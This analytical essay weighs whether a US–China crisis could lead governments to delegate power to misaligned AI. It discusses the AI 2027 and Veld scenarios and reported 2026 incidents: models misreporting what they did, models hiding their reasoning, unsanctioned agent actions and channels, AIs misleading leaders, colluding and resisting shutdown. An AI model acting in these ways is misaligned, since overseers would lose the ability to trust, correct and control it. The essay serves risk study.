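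In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe, she said. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

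This is good evidence that a company with close competitors can act on a warning. But the decision was easier than OpenBrain's, because OpenAI could keep selling the previous model and expected its next ones to be more capable. OpenBrain would have to go back to Agent-3, which is far weaker than Agent-4. At the time of the committee's vote, OpenBrain also has no plans to sell Agent-4. The committee is deciding whether to keep using it for research inside the company, which cancelling a release wouldn't stop.

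According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain did say that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as in customers' hands. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before anyone uses it internally. Under such a rule, the people who wanted to use Agent-4 would have had to show that it was safe. However, the evaluation could miss misalignment, and the company could change the rule.

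A pause of the same length also gives up more progress as AI speeds up research. In AI 2027, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-week pause like OpenAI's would give up progress that used to take about two years.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Anthropic replaced this promise with a weaker one on 24 February 2026.

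Anthropic explained the change in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

The company still promised to delay development if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures, in which case it will at least match them. Neither promise would cover OpenBrain in October 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind and Washington has no way to check DeepCent's safeguards. A company with Anthropic's policy might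 still stop, but it wouldn't have promised to. These were the terms in February, and Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

The policy has the same structure as the assurance game between two governments deciding whether to delegate. Anthropic is willing to hold back if it is confident that others are doing the same. In June it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

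Inconclusive evidence was one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

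In these cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution despite its doubt, but the doubt made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. A similar problem could arise in a US–China crisis, when researchers inside a company might be convinced of a danger but need to convince a president.

The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. In August Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

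By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow for more security work.

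### Which rival did they mean?

The companies mostly gave commercial reasons for these decisions. Neither the introduction to Anthropic's new policy nor its announcement mentions China. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor reports an executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had already reserved a similar right in 2025, saying it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The employees who talked to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

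People cited rivalry with China mainly as a general argument against slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July petition that The Next Web covered in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Axios identified two obstacles: the enormous sums already invested, and the fear among American companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

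Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a different conclusion from the rivalry. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China. Distillation means training one model on another's output. If such controls kept China further behind, American companies could be more careful.

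A crisis would make China matter more. A president can deal with commercial rivalry by ordering every American company to slow down at the same time, but can't give orders to Chinese ones. Some companies might welcome the order. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for rules to slow it down when they realise they can't keep up, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

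After 2026, it's hard to believe that leaders would ignore every warning. They would probably accept a delay of a few weeks, at least if they had an older system to fall back on. But nobody that year had to choose between shelving a suspect AI for several months and losing a lead over China during a crisis. Leaders facing that choice could easily vote as OpenBrain's committee did.

### Does the AI have lasting aims of its own?

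The scenarios also depend on a suspect AI exploiting the crisis if leaders keep it running. For that to happen, the AI must have lasting aims of its own and be able to mislead leaders about a foreign threat, and the rival country's AI must prefer bargaining with it to exposing it. The evidence is strongest for lasting aims, but even that evidence is incomplete.

Agent-4 in AI 2027 illustrates what such aims might look like. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, the way a chief executive might treat regulations. Its individual copies don't mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. AI 2027 attributes these aims to Agent-4's training, which mostly rewarded success, with only a small part devoted to honesty.

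Real systems have shown some of the behaviour that this account predicts. One example is the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

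Some of these incidents are less sinister than they sound. Axios reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, but only after the company had accidentally given them internet access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much too far, but they were pursuing a goal that people had given them, a high score on a hacking test, and that goal could have disappeared when the test ended. None of these cases clearly shows an AI like Agent-4, which has aims that last from one task to the next and will do badly at some tasks now to gain influence later.

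The dishonesty of GPT-6.1 Astra is more worrying, because people rely on a system's reports to learn what it has done. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. A model could do this just to protect its score, but if developers can't trust the reasoning it shows them, they can't use that reasoning to rule out longer-term plans.

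In a crisis, even an AI with a limited aim could cause trouble. An air-defence system trained to let no missile through could exaggerate a threat even if it had no plan to take over the world and its task lasted only as long as the crisis.

Anthropic's policy covers a danger much like the one Agent-4 poses. It warns that AI systems used widely within AI companies could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage. It adds that AI may later do much of the research behind that argument, so developers should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

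### Could an AI mislead leaders about a foreign threat?

According to Fortune, researchers at Cornell University and MIT found in experiments that talking to a chatbot was an effective way to get people to question conspiracy theories. People are notoriously hard to argue out of such theories, but the chatbot had the advantage of arguing for the truth. It would be harder to convince a president that China is about to attack when it isn't, because the president has expert advisers and secret information to check the claim against.

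A misaligned AI would persuade leaders more easily if its story fit what they already believed. In Veld's scenario, Chinese researchers use Deep-1 to interpret the American tests that found Agent-4 was probably misaligned. Deep-1 encourages them to doubt the results, and most come to lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is at least as trustworthy as its American rival. The story that the United States shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance appeals to Chinese leaders, who already believe that America wants to dominate the world. Even so, AI Futures Project has DeepCent freeze its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution.

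The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 is the closest real example, but it came from a mistake, not an attempt to deceive.

A serious objection to the scenarios is that intelligence services would normally check a dramatic claim against separate sources, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and human agents. If a false claim had a one in ten chance of getting past each of three independent checks, it would get past all three only one time in a thousand.

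However, the checks are no longer independent if one AI interprets the satellite images, translates the messages and summarises the agents' reports. If that AI is trying to promote the claim, it can make all three sources seem to agree. Keeping even one source out of its control would bring the chance back down to one in ten. An intelligence service that uses AI for nearly everything could therefore gain a lot from keeping one small team that works without AI or uses a very different system.

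Separate sources are also less useful for checking claims about the future. A satellite can show whether missiles have left their base, but not whether China's AI will design a much better missile by the spring. Agent-5's warning to the American military in *AI 2027* is largely about weapons that China is still developing. Leaders don't like to assume such a warning is wrong, and in a crisis they may have to decide before anyone has finished checking it.

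An AI with no hidden aims could also mislead the leaders it serves. Rendall and colleagues point out that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced AI systems, so a loyal AI might pass on an enemy's deception. They also cite Kenneth Payne's argument that, during the Cuban missile crisis, an AI built to assume both sides were perfectly rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

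An AI may not need to mislead an official about a threat if it can get what it needs more directly. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more permissions. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which is sensible but would be hard to maintain in a crisis in which the task kept growing.

### Would rival AIs bargain with each other?

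In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal in 2029, and in Veld's scenario, three AIs divide up space. For a bargain like this to work, the AIs need a shared interest, a way to communicate, a reason to trust each other and a way to enforce the terms.

Two misaligned AIs may want quite different things, but it is easy to imagine a shared interest, because both have reason to fear that people will replace them. An AI that serves its government faithfully gains little if the government shuts it down as soon as a better model arrives. The AI Futures Project reasons that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably both end up powerless compared with the United States without cooperation.

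Two AIs won't always have enough to gain from colluding. Suppose they would split the world equally if they succeeded, but have only a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Each can then expect 10 percent of what it might gain from controlling everything. If an AI expected more than that from turning the other in, it should report the offer. Governments might therefore prevent some bargains by offering larger rewards for loyalty, though an AI would need a reason to believe their promises.

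It would be harder for the two sides' AIs to communicate. In Veld's scenario, DeepCent solves this problem for them by giving Deep-1 a stolen copy of Agent-4 to study. The message board built by OpenAI's agents shows that AI systems can set up a channel nobody asked for, but those agents worked for the same company. Two military AIs on opposite sides would run on networks that their governments had tried hard to separate, especially in a crisis. They might have more opportunities to communicate in peacetime, when officials could use both of them to prepare for talks.

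The AIs also need a reason to trust each other, because each would do best by cooperating until it could seize power alone. In Veld's scenario, they merge. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both models work throughout DeepCent's research, and AI Futures Project argues that neither betrays the other because neither can win without help. That reason holds only while they remain roughly equal or have something to offer. By the time DeepCent freezes Agent-4, it has already given Deep-2 its main contribution, a large set of better algorithms. Agent-4 remains useful because it can win over other governments, but in a different scenario Deep-2 might have stopped cooperating with it.

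Enforcement is probably the weakest part. In both scenarios, the AIs build a new system, Consensus-1, to uphold their deal. Veld compares it to a government that neighbours accept because they don't want to be robbed by each other. But Consensus-1 would need to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs in his scenario expect that making enough suitable chips will take nearly a year. Until then, the deal could collapse at any time.

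The AIs would also have to solve the problem their developers failed to solve when they left them misaligned, which is how to give an AI the right aims. They would have to give Consensus-1 a precise mixture of their own aims, even though each would have a reason to tilt the mixture in its favour. They would be much better than people at setting an AI's aims, but they would also be building something more powerful than themselves. Veld's AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have succeeded.

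A complete bargain between the two countries' AIs therefore seems unlikely in a crisis lasting weeks. It becomes more plausible over a year or two if both governments let their AIs design treaties and chips. But both AIs could exploit a crisis without any bargain. If each exaggerated the threat from the other country to gain more authority, their lies would reinforce each other.

### Could one AI expose another?

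The deception lasts only if the rival's AI stays silent or fails to convince anyone. A government could ask one AI to investigate another, as the American government does in Veld's scenario. It isolates a few copies of Agent-4 and Elara-3 so that they can't coordinate with the rest, and gives each the other's records. The honest AI has an advantage because, in Veld's words, "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". The test isn't conclusive, but it gives the President enough evidence to act.

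Having several AI companies makes it more likely that at least one will build a trustworthy system, but also that at least one will build a dangerous one. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of AI Futures Project. A dishonest AI also has advantages, because it can break laws, harm people and act without permission, while an aligned AI may have to wait for approval.

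In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported unauthorised behaviour by AIs in tests. This suggests that companies using similar training methods run into similar problems, which makes it less likely that a competitor's AI would be honest. But two dishonest AIs might not be on the same side, and if each could gain by exposing the other, investigators might learn something from both.

American officials would find it much harder to use an accusation from the other side of a US–China crisis. If a Chinese AI discovered that America's AI was deceiving the President, it would have to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to tell Washington. American officials would suspect a trick to make them switch off their best system, and their own AI would agree. Officials would be more likely to believe a rival American company's AI, unless the government had already merged all the companies to win the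 race.

### Stories that need no misaligned AI

The flash war stories, "Hot War", *Strong Artificial Intelligence* and the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* don't depend on any of these assumptions. Whether the production web does is disputed.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The stories with and without misaligned AI share this vulnerability, since the trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A crisis could create it by giving AI systems more authority, even if every system involved was loyal.

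The difference between a malfunctioning AI and a misaligned one matters most after something has gone wrong. A malfunctioning system won't try to stop people from repairing it or switching it off, so they can take back control if they notice the fault in time, still know how to do the work themselves and aren't too afraid of what the rival will do in the meantime.

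## How delegation spreads beyond the military, and whether it can be reversed

In the last two steps towards a handover, delegation spreads from the armed forces to the rest of the country, and people then can't reverse it. People can switch off a faulty air-defence system and defend the city by hand if they still have crews who know how. That gets much harder once the same AI also runs the missile factories, the power stations and the ministry that pays for them.

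### From missiles to ministries

Delegation could spread from military planning into the civilian economy and government. An AI that plans a military campaign tracks which missiles are running short, so officials ask it to schedule the factories that make them. The factories then need new buildings, electricity, financing and permits, and the civil servants who issue the permits become the slowest part of the process. At each stage, the AI needs legal authority, machines for the physical work, data from the organisations involved and enough public consent that nobody stops it.

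| Stage | Legal authority | Robots | Data links | Public consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms production | Power to direct private factories | Some; people can do much of the assembly at first | Stocks and output of thousands of suppliers | Easy to get in a crisis |
| Construction | Exemptions from planning and labour rules | Many, or people who follow an AI's instructions | Surveys, deliveries and progress on each site | Neighbours and unions may object |
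| Energy | Licences for plants and power lines | Many to build them, few to run them | Live access to the controls of the grid | Depends on bills and blackouts |
| Finance | Permission to lend and move money without a person's approval | None | Accounts and payments, mostly digital already | Lasts until people lose their savings |
| Civil administration | Power to decide cases, or officials who sign what the AI drafts | None | Tax, health and benefit records | Depends on whether people can appeal |

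Finance and civil administration can be run without robots, so AI could take them over before it builds anything. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months of December 2027, before the industrial zones appear. The law is also a weaker barrier here than it looks, because where a statute requires a named official to decide each case, the official can comply by signing whatever the AI has drafted.

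A US–China crisis would make some of these conditions easier to meet. The Defense Production Act already lets an American president direct private industry, and a frightened legislature can waive planning rules within days. Voters who would normally object to a nearby factory might accept one if they expected an attack. But an emergency law can't produce robots, and a crisis might make data harder to share, because security officials who feared Chinese hackers would want to disconnect factories and power grids from the outside networks that a central planner needs.

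A long war could spread delegation further than a short crisis. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that after years of fighting, fragile states might use AI to replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Failures would then be harder to notice, to trace to a particular system and to stop. They call this speculative, and add that the effect could reverse if AI helped officials instead of replacing them. The United States and China have much stronger institutions, which a confrontation of a few weeks probably wouldn't wear down.

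### A million robots a month

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the American and Chinese zones produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. How far current production is from that rate depends on what counts as a robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners. If these count, the world was already making more than a million robots a month that year.

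Industrial robots, mainly the mechanical arms in factories, are a fairer comparison. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, or about 50,000 a month. The number of doublings from there to the figure in the story is

log₂(1,000,000 / 50,000) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3

Humanoid robots have further to go, although their numbers are growing much faster. The market research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a count of over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese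 companies alone. The highest of these three counts is less than twice the lowest.

| Type of robot | Period | Average per month | Doublings to a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 2025 | 1,300 | 9.6 |
| Humanoids | Third quarter of 2026 | 5,300 | 7.6 |
| Industrial robots | 2025 | 50,000 | 4.3 |
| Industrial robots | 2026, forecast | 55,000 | 4.2 |
| Wheeled robots | 2025 | 2,750,000 | Already past it |

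In the story, most of this growth has to happen in the second half of 2028. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which implies about 750,000 in 2028, or 62,500 a month. Reaching a million a month within six months would take four doublings, one every six weeks. At the 9 percent annual growth the federation forecasts for 2026, a single doubling takes eight years.

People could build some of these robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine superintelligent AIs redesigning the robots, directing human workers and converting existing factories about five times as fast as governments have managed in past wars. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that having AIs direct human labour could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be more productive, organisations would be better run and more people would do manual work. A tenfold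 increase in robot production would account for 3.3 of the four doublings.

They would be very unlikely to do it in six months, though. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and over two years in most Western countries. An American car plant takes six to ten months to convert. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and a million humanoids a month would need 24 times as many gearboxes.

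If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. *AI 2027* puts production at 12 million robots a year two years earlier. Denain and Rivière's forecast assumes that people manage the expansion and mostly leaves out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might beat it. It could, for example, design a robot with fewer gearboxes, but it would still have to wait for somebody to make the machine tools.

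China would also start far ahead. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the United States installed almost 38,500. To make half a million a month, China would need about 4.1 doublings and the United States about 7.3, even assuming that every robot installed in the United States was built there. Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, have about three-quarters of the world market for humanoids, and they could hardly keep supplying American factories during a confrontation over Taiwan.

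### Could an economy double in a year?

*AI 2027* also says that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and faster because it trades with the human economy. One of its reference points is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because the factory buys its steel, chips and electricity from other industries, which would have to double as well.

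*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots and chips replaced human workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder treated robots and chips as products that the economy can manufacture like any other, and calculated that the industries, growing together, could at most double in size roughly every year.

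Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them, but robots would remove that limit. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips makes little difference to Binder's estimate. Allowing for construction delays gives a doubling time of well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

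These figures describe an economy that is already fully automated. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy. During that transition, total output takes several years to double because robots and the tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. So the research supports the growth rate in *AI 2027* much better than the date it gives.

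The two figures in the story are also inconsistent unless existing factories are converted. If robot production started at 62,500 a month in mid-2028 and doubled every year, it would reach a million a month in mid-2032. Agent-5 could still hold power through its advice during those extra years, but it would need human workers for longer, and people would have more time to notice that something was wrong.

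Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. Either could speed things up, though permits and politics could slow them down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests that the number of robots might eventually double within months, and compares this to how fast fruit flies breed, but notes that expanding robot production, unlike breeding flies, can require planning approval.

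### Do organisations set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such limits will matter more than anything AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, and adoption is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A later guide in their newsletter of the same name adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems and would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

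After a year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But while AI may find a new drug quickly, for example, the clinical trials take years. *AI 2027* makes a small concession to this view. In its 2028, new medicines pass through the American regulator at a speed that is unprecedented but still "excruciatingly slow".

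The history of past technologies mostly supports them. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* points out that industrial revolutions have typically added 0.5 to 1 percent a year to productivity over several decades. Arms production can grow slowly even when a war makes it urgent. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American and European output of artillery shells grew about 1.7-fold a year, according to Denain and Rivière. At that rate, output doubles every 16 months, and shells are far simpler than robots.

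The main evidence that AI will spread quickly comes from software. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and rails. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does best where success is easy to check. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

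It's risky to generalise from AI companies. They build the tools they adopt, their work is already digital, and they can usually rerun a program that fails. An electricity company that tested a new control system on a live grid could black out a city. However, the armed forces also adopted AI quickly for choosing targets in the Iran war, even though targeting mistakes are dangerous.

Binder also argues that a few tasks that AI can't do would not hold the economy back much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, they could leave the other nineteen to machines, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But this assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If that task were licensing nuclear plants, for example, a laid-off welder couldn't take it up immediately.

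Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that AI will spread slowly through factories and power stations, at least for the first few years. Their argument applies less to a handover of power, because a cabinet can begin to follow an AI's advice without building anything. A crisis would also weaken some of the limits they rely on, because governments can suspend rules quickly, though shortages of trained people or gearboxes would last just as long.

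### Four obstacles to taking power back

Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, reversing delegation requires that people can choose a different goal and reach it, as well as switch the AI off. To do that, they need accurate information, somebody to decide and the means to act. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so stays hungry. A government that shut down its AI and then couldn't run the electricity grid would be in a similar position.

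People depend more on AI as the AI-run economy grows. Suppose that economy doubles every year while the part people could run without AI stays the same size. After four years, that part is a sixteenth of the total. It was once enough for everyone to live on, so going back to it would at first be more a political disaster than a physical one. It would become a physical disaster if the old equipment were gone, and in *AI 2027* the robot economy cannibalises the human one. Officials become dependent much sooner. In the scenario, losing the AI system Agent-5 would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

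The rival's continued use of AI is a separate obstacle to reversal. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If two countries started out equal and one gave up its AI for two years while the other carried on, the first would end up with a quarter of the other's output. Even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from building an automated economy, and Binder thinks somebody would find the profits too tempting.

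Some officials and investors would also lose from a reversal. In *AI 2027*, early investors in the zones become trillionaires, which makes it easy to win approval for more zones. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe how a president could replace subordinates with loyal AIs and gain far more control over the government than any predecessor had. This obstacle can arise without misaligned AI, and a perfectly obedient system might make it worse.

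Resistance by the AI does require an AI with aims of its own, and it grows as the AI gains physical power. In the story, people could probably still shut down Agent-5 in late 2027, but two years later everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight. If robot production took until 2032 to reach the story's level, this obstacle would probably arise only after the other three had made people reluctant to act.

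| Obstacle | What a ceasefire would change | What else reversal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | It would give people time to rebuild | Trained staff and working equipment |
| The rival's continued use | It would help only if both sides also gave up their AI | Inspections, and limits on other countries |
| Officials who benefit | They would lose their best excuse | Courts, elections or a legislature that can overrule them |
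| Resistance by the AI | Nothing | A shutdown before the AI can defend itself |

A ceasefire alone would not completely remove any of the four. Each government would still worry about what the other's AI could do in the next crisis. Removing that worry would also take an agreement about AI, which can create a new obstacle. In *AI 2027*, both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1 as part of the peace deal. According to an appendix, once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, that infrastructure must hunt down any hidden data centre that breaks the treaty. A government that wanted its old systems back would then have to fight its own infrastructure.

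### An emergency that outlived its crisis

Governments have kept emergency powers long after much smaller crises ended. In November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency every year for more than four decades. They justified the renewals to Congress on the grounds that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the United States was still carrying out the agreements that had freed the hostages.

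Two of the four obstacles were present here, since the hostility continued and the powers were useful to the presidents who held them. A president could renew the emergency with one notice a year, while Congress could end it against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. But nobody's livelihood depended on the declaration the way a country might depend on an AI-run grid.

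Australia withdrew authority from an automated welfare scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015 the government used software to spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, compare the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and demand repayment if the two didn't match. The method produced false debts for people with irregular work. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. In 2020 the government promised to repay about A$720 million. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the scheme would not comply with the law.

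Robodebt was an easy case to reverse. Australia had no rival running a better version, the software didn't resist, and staff had recently done the same checks by hand. The main obstacle was that ministers and senior officials wanted the savings and didn't want to admit a mistake. Stopping the scheme still took more than four years. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance of control only about three months after the vote to keep using Agent-4.

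The Federal Court could also judge the scheme independently, because its judges didn't rely on the software to interpret the law or check whether the debts were real. If judges, auditors and members of parliament all used the same AI as the ministry they were checking, a victim of a scheme like Robodebt could still bring a case, but the AI might influence both the evidence and the judgment.

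## How likely the whole chain is

A US–China crisis leads to a handover by this route only if all six links hold, from the confrontation itself to people's inability to take power back. Suppose each link has a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have already happened. The chance of the whole chain is then

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent, although every link is more likely than not. The result depends heavily on the numbers that go in. At 60 percent per link it falls to 5 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 53 percent.

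It is easy to forget that the probability of each link assumes the earlier ones have happened. To estimate the third link, that leaders overrule warnings about their AI, a forecaster should picture leaders who are already in a confrontation and have given an AI authority out of fear. Such leaders are probably more willing than an average government to ignore a worried engineer.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier

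In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would also suspend relations. Their average answer was 0.47 percent.

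The longer story can't be more likely, because relations break down in every future in which both events happen. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more likely the conjunction fallacy. Students made this mistake too. They gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1 percent to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening.

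Readers may likewise find "China blockades Taiwan and the president puts an AI in command of the Pacific fleet" more likely than "a president puts an AI in command of the Pacific fleet", although the shorter sentence can't be less likely, because it also covers every other reason a president might have for doing so.

Scenarios also make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A chain like this one could break because a contract ran late, a general disliked the software or a test went badly at a critical time. None of these would make much of a story, but the chance that at least one of them happens could be quite high. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

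### How multiplying goes wrong

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew on the same psychology to criticize the best-known of these stories, calling it "a house of improbable longshots". He assumed that eight things had to happen as described, gave each a 5 percent chance and treated them as independent, which put the chance of all eight happening at about 4 in 100 billion.

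Kokotajlo would agree that this exact scenario is very unlikely, but the calculation is a poor guide to whether something similar will happen. As Marcus himself points out, a delay in one step delays every step that depends on it, and a handover in 2031 would be no better for the people living through it than one in 2028.

Assuming that the steps are independent distorts the estimate even more. If AI became good enough to do most AI research, several later steps would become more likely at once. If that step had a 5 percent chance, and each of the other seven had a 60 percent chance once it had happened, the whole chain would have a 0.14 percent chance. That is about 36 million times the result for eight independent steps at 5 percent each. AI doing most AI research also no longer looks very unlikely, since real progress has been only somewhat slower than in the scenario.

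In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to this way of estimating altogether. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through to win it and gave each a 50 percent chance, which made about 2 percent in all. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent.

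Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably not imagined how much he would change his mind about a candidate who had already surprised him four times. People also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities like 95 percent because these sound overconfident. Adding more stages can therefore push the estimate for almost anything towards zero. But one commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke their forecasts into stages, so the method can work if the probabilities are good.

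An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the leaders in a crisis are equally likely to be reckless or cautious. Each of the six links has a 90 percent chance with reckless leaders and a 50 percent chance with cautious ones. The average is still 70 percent per link, but the chance of the whole chain is

(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.27

which is more than double the original 12 percent. If the first five links have held, there is a 95 percent chance that the leaders are reckless, and the sixth link has an 88 percent chance.

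A shared cause can also make one link more likely and another less likely. Multiplying the links' average probabilities then overestimates the probability of the whole chain. For example, a war violent enough to frighten leaders into delegating to AI might also destroy the chip factories that the AI depends on.

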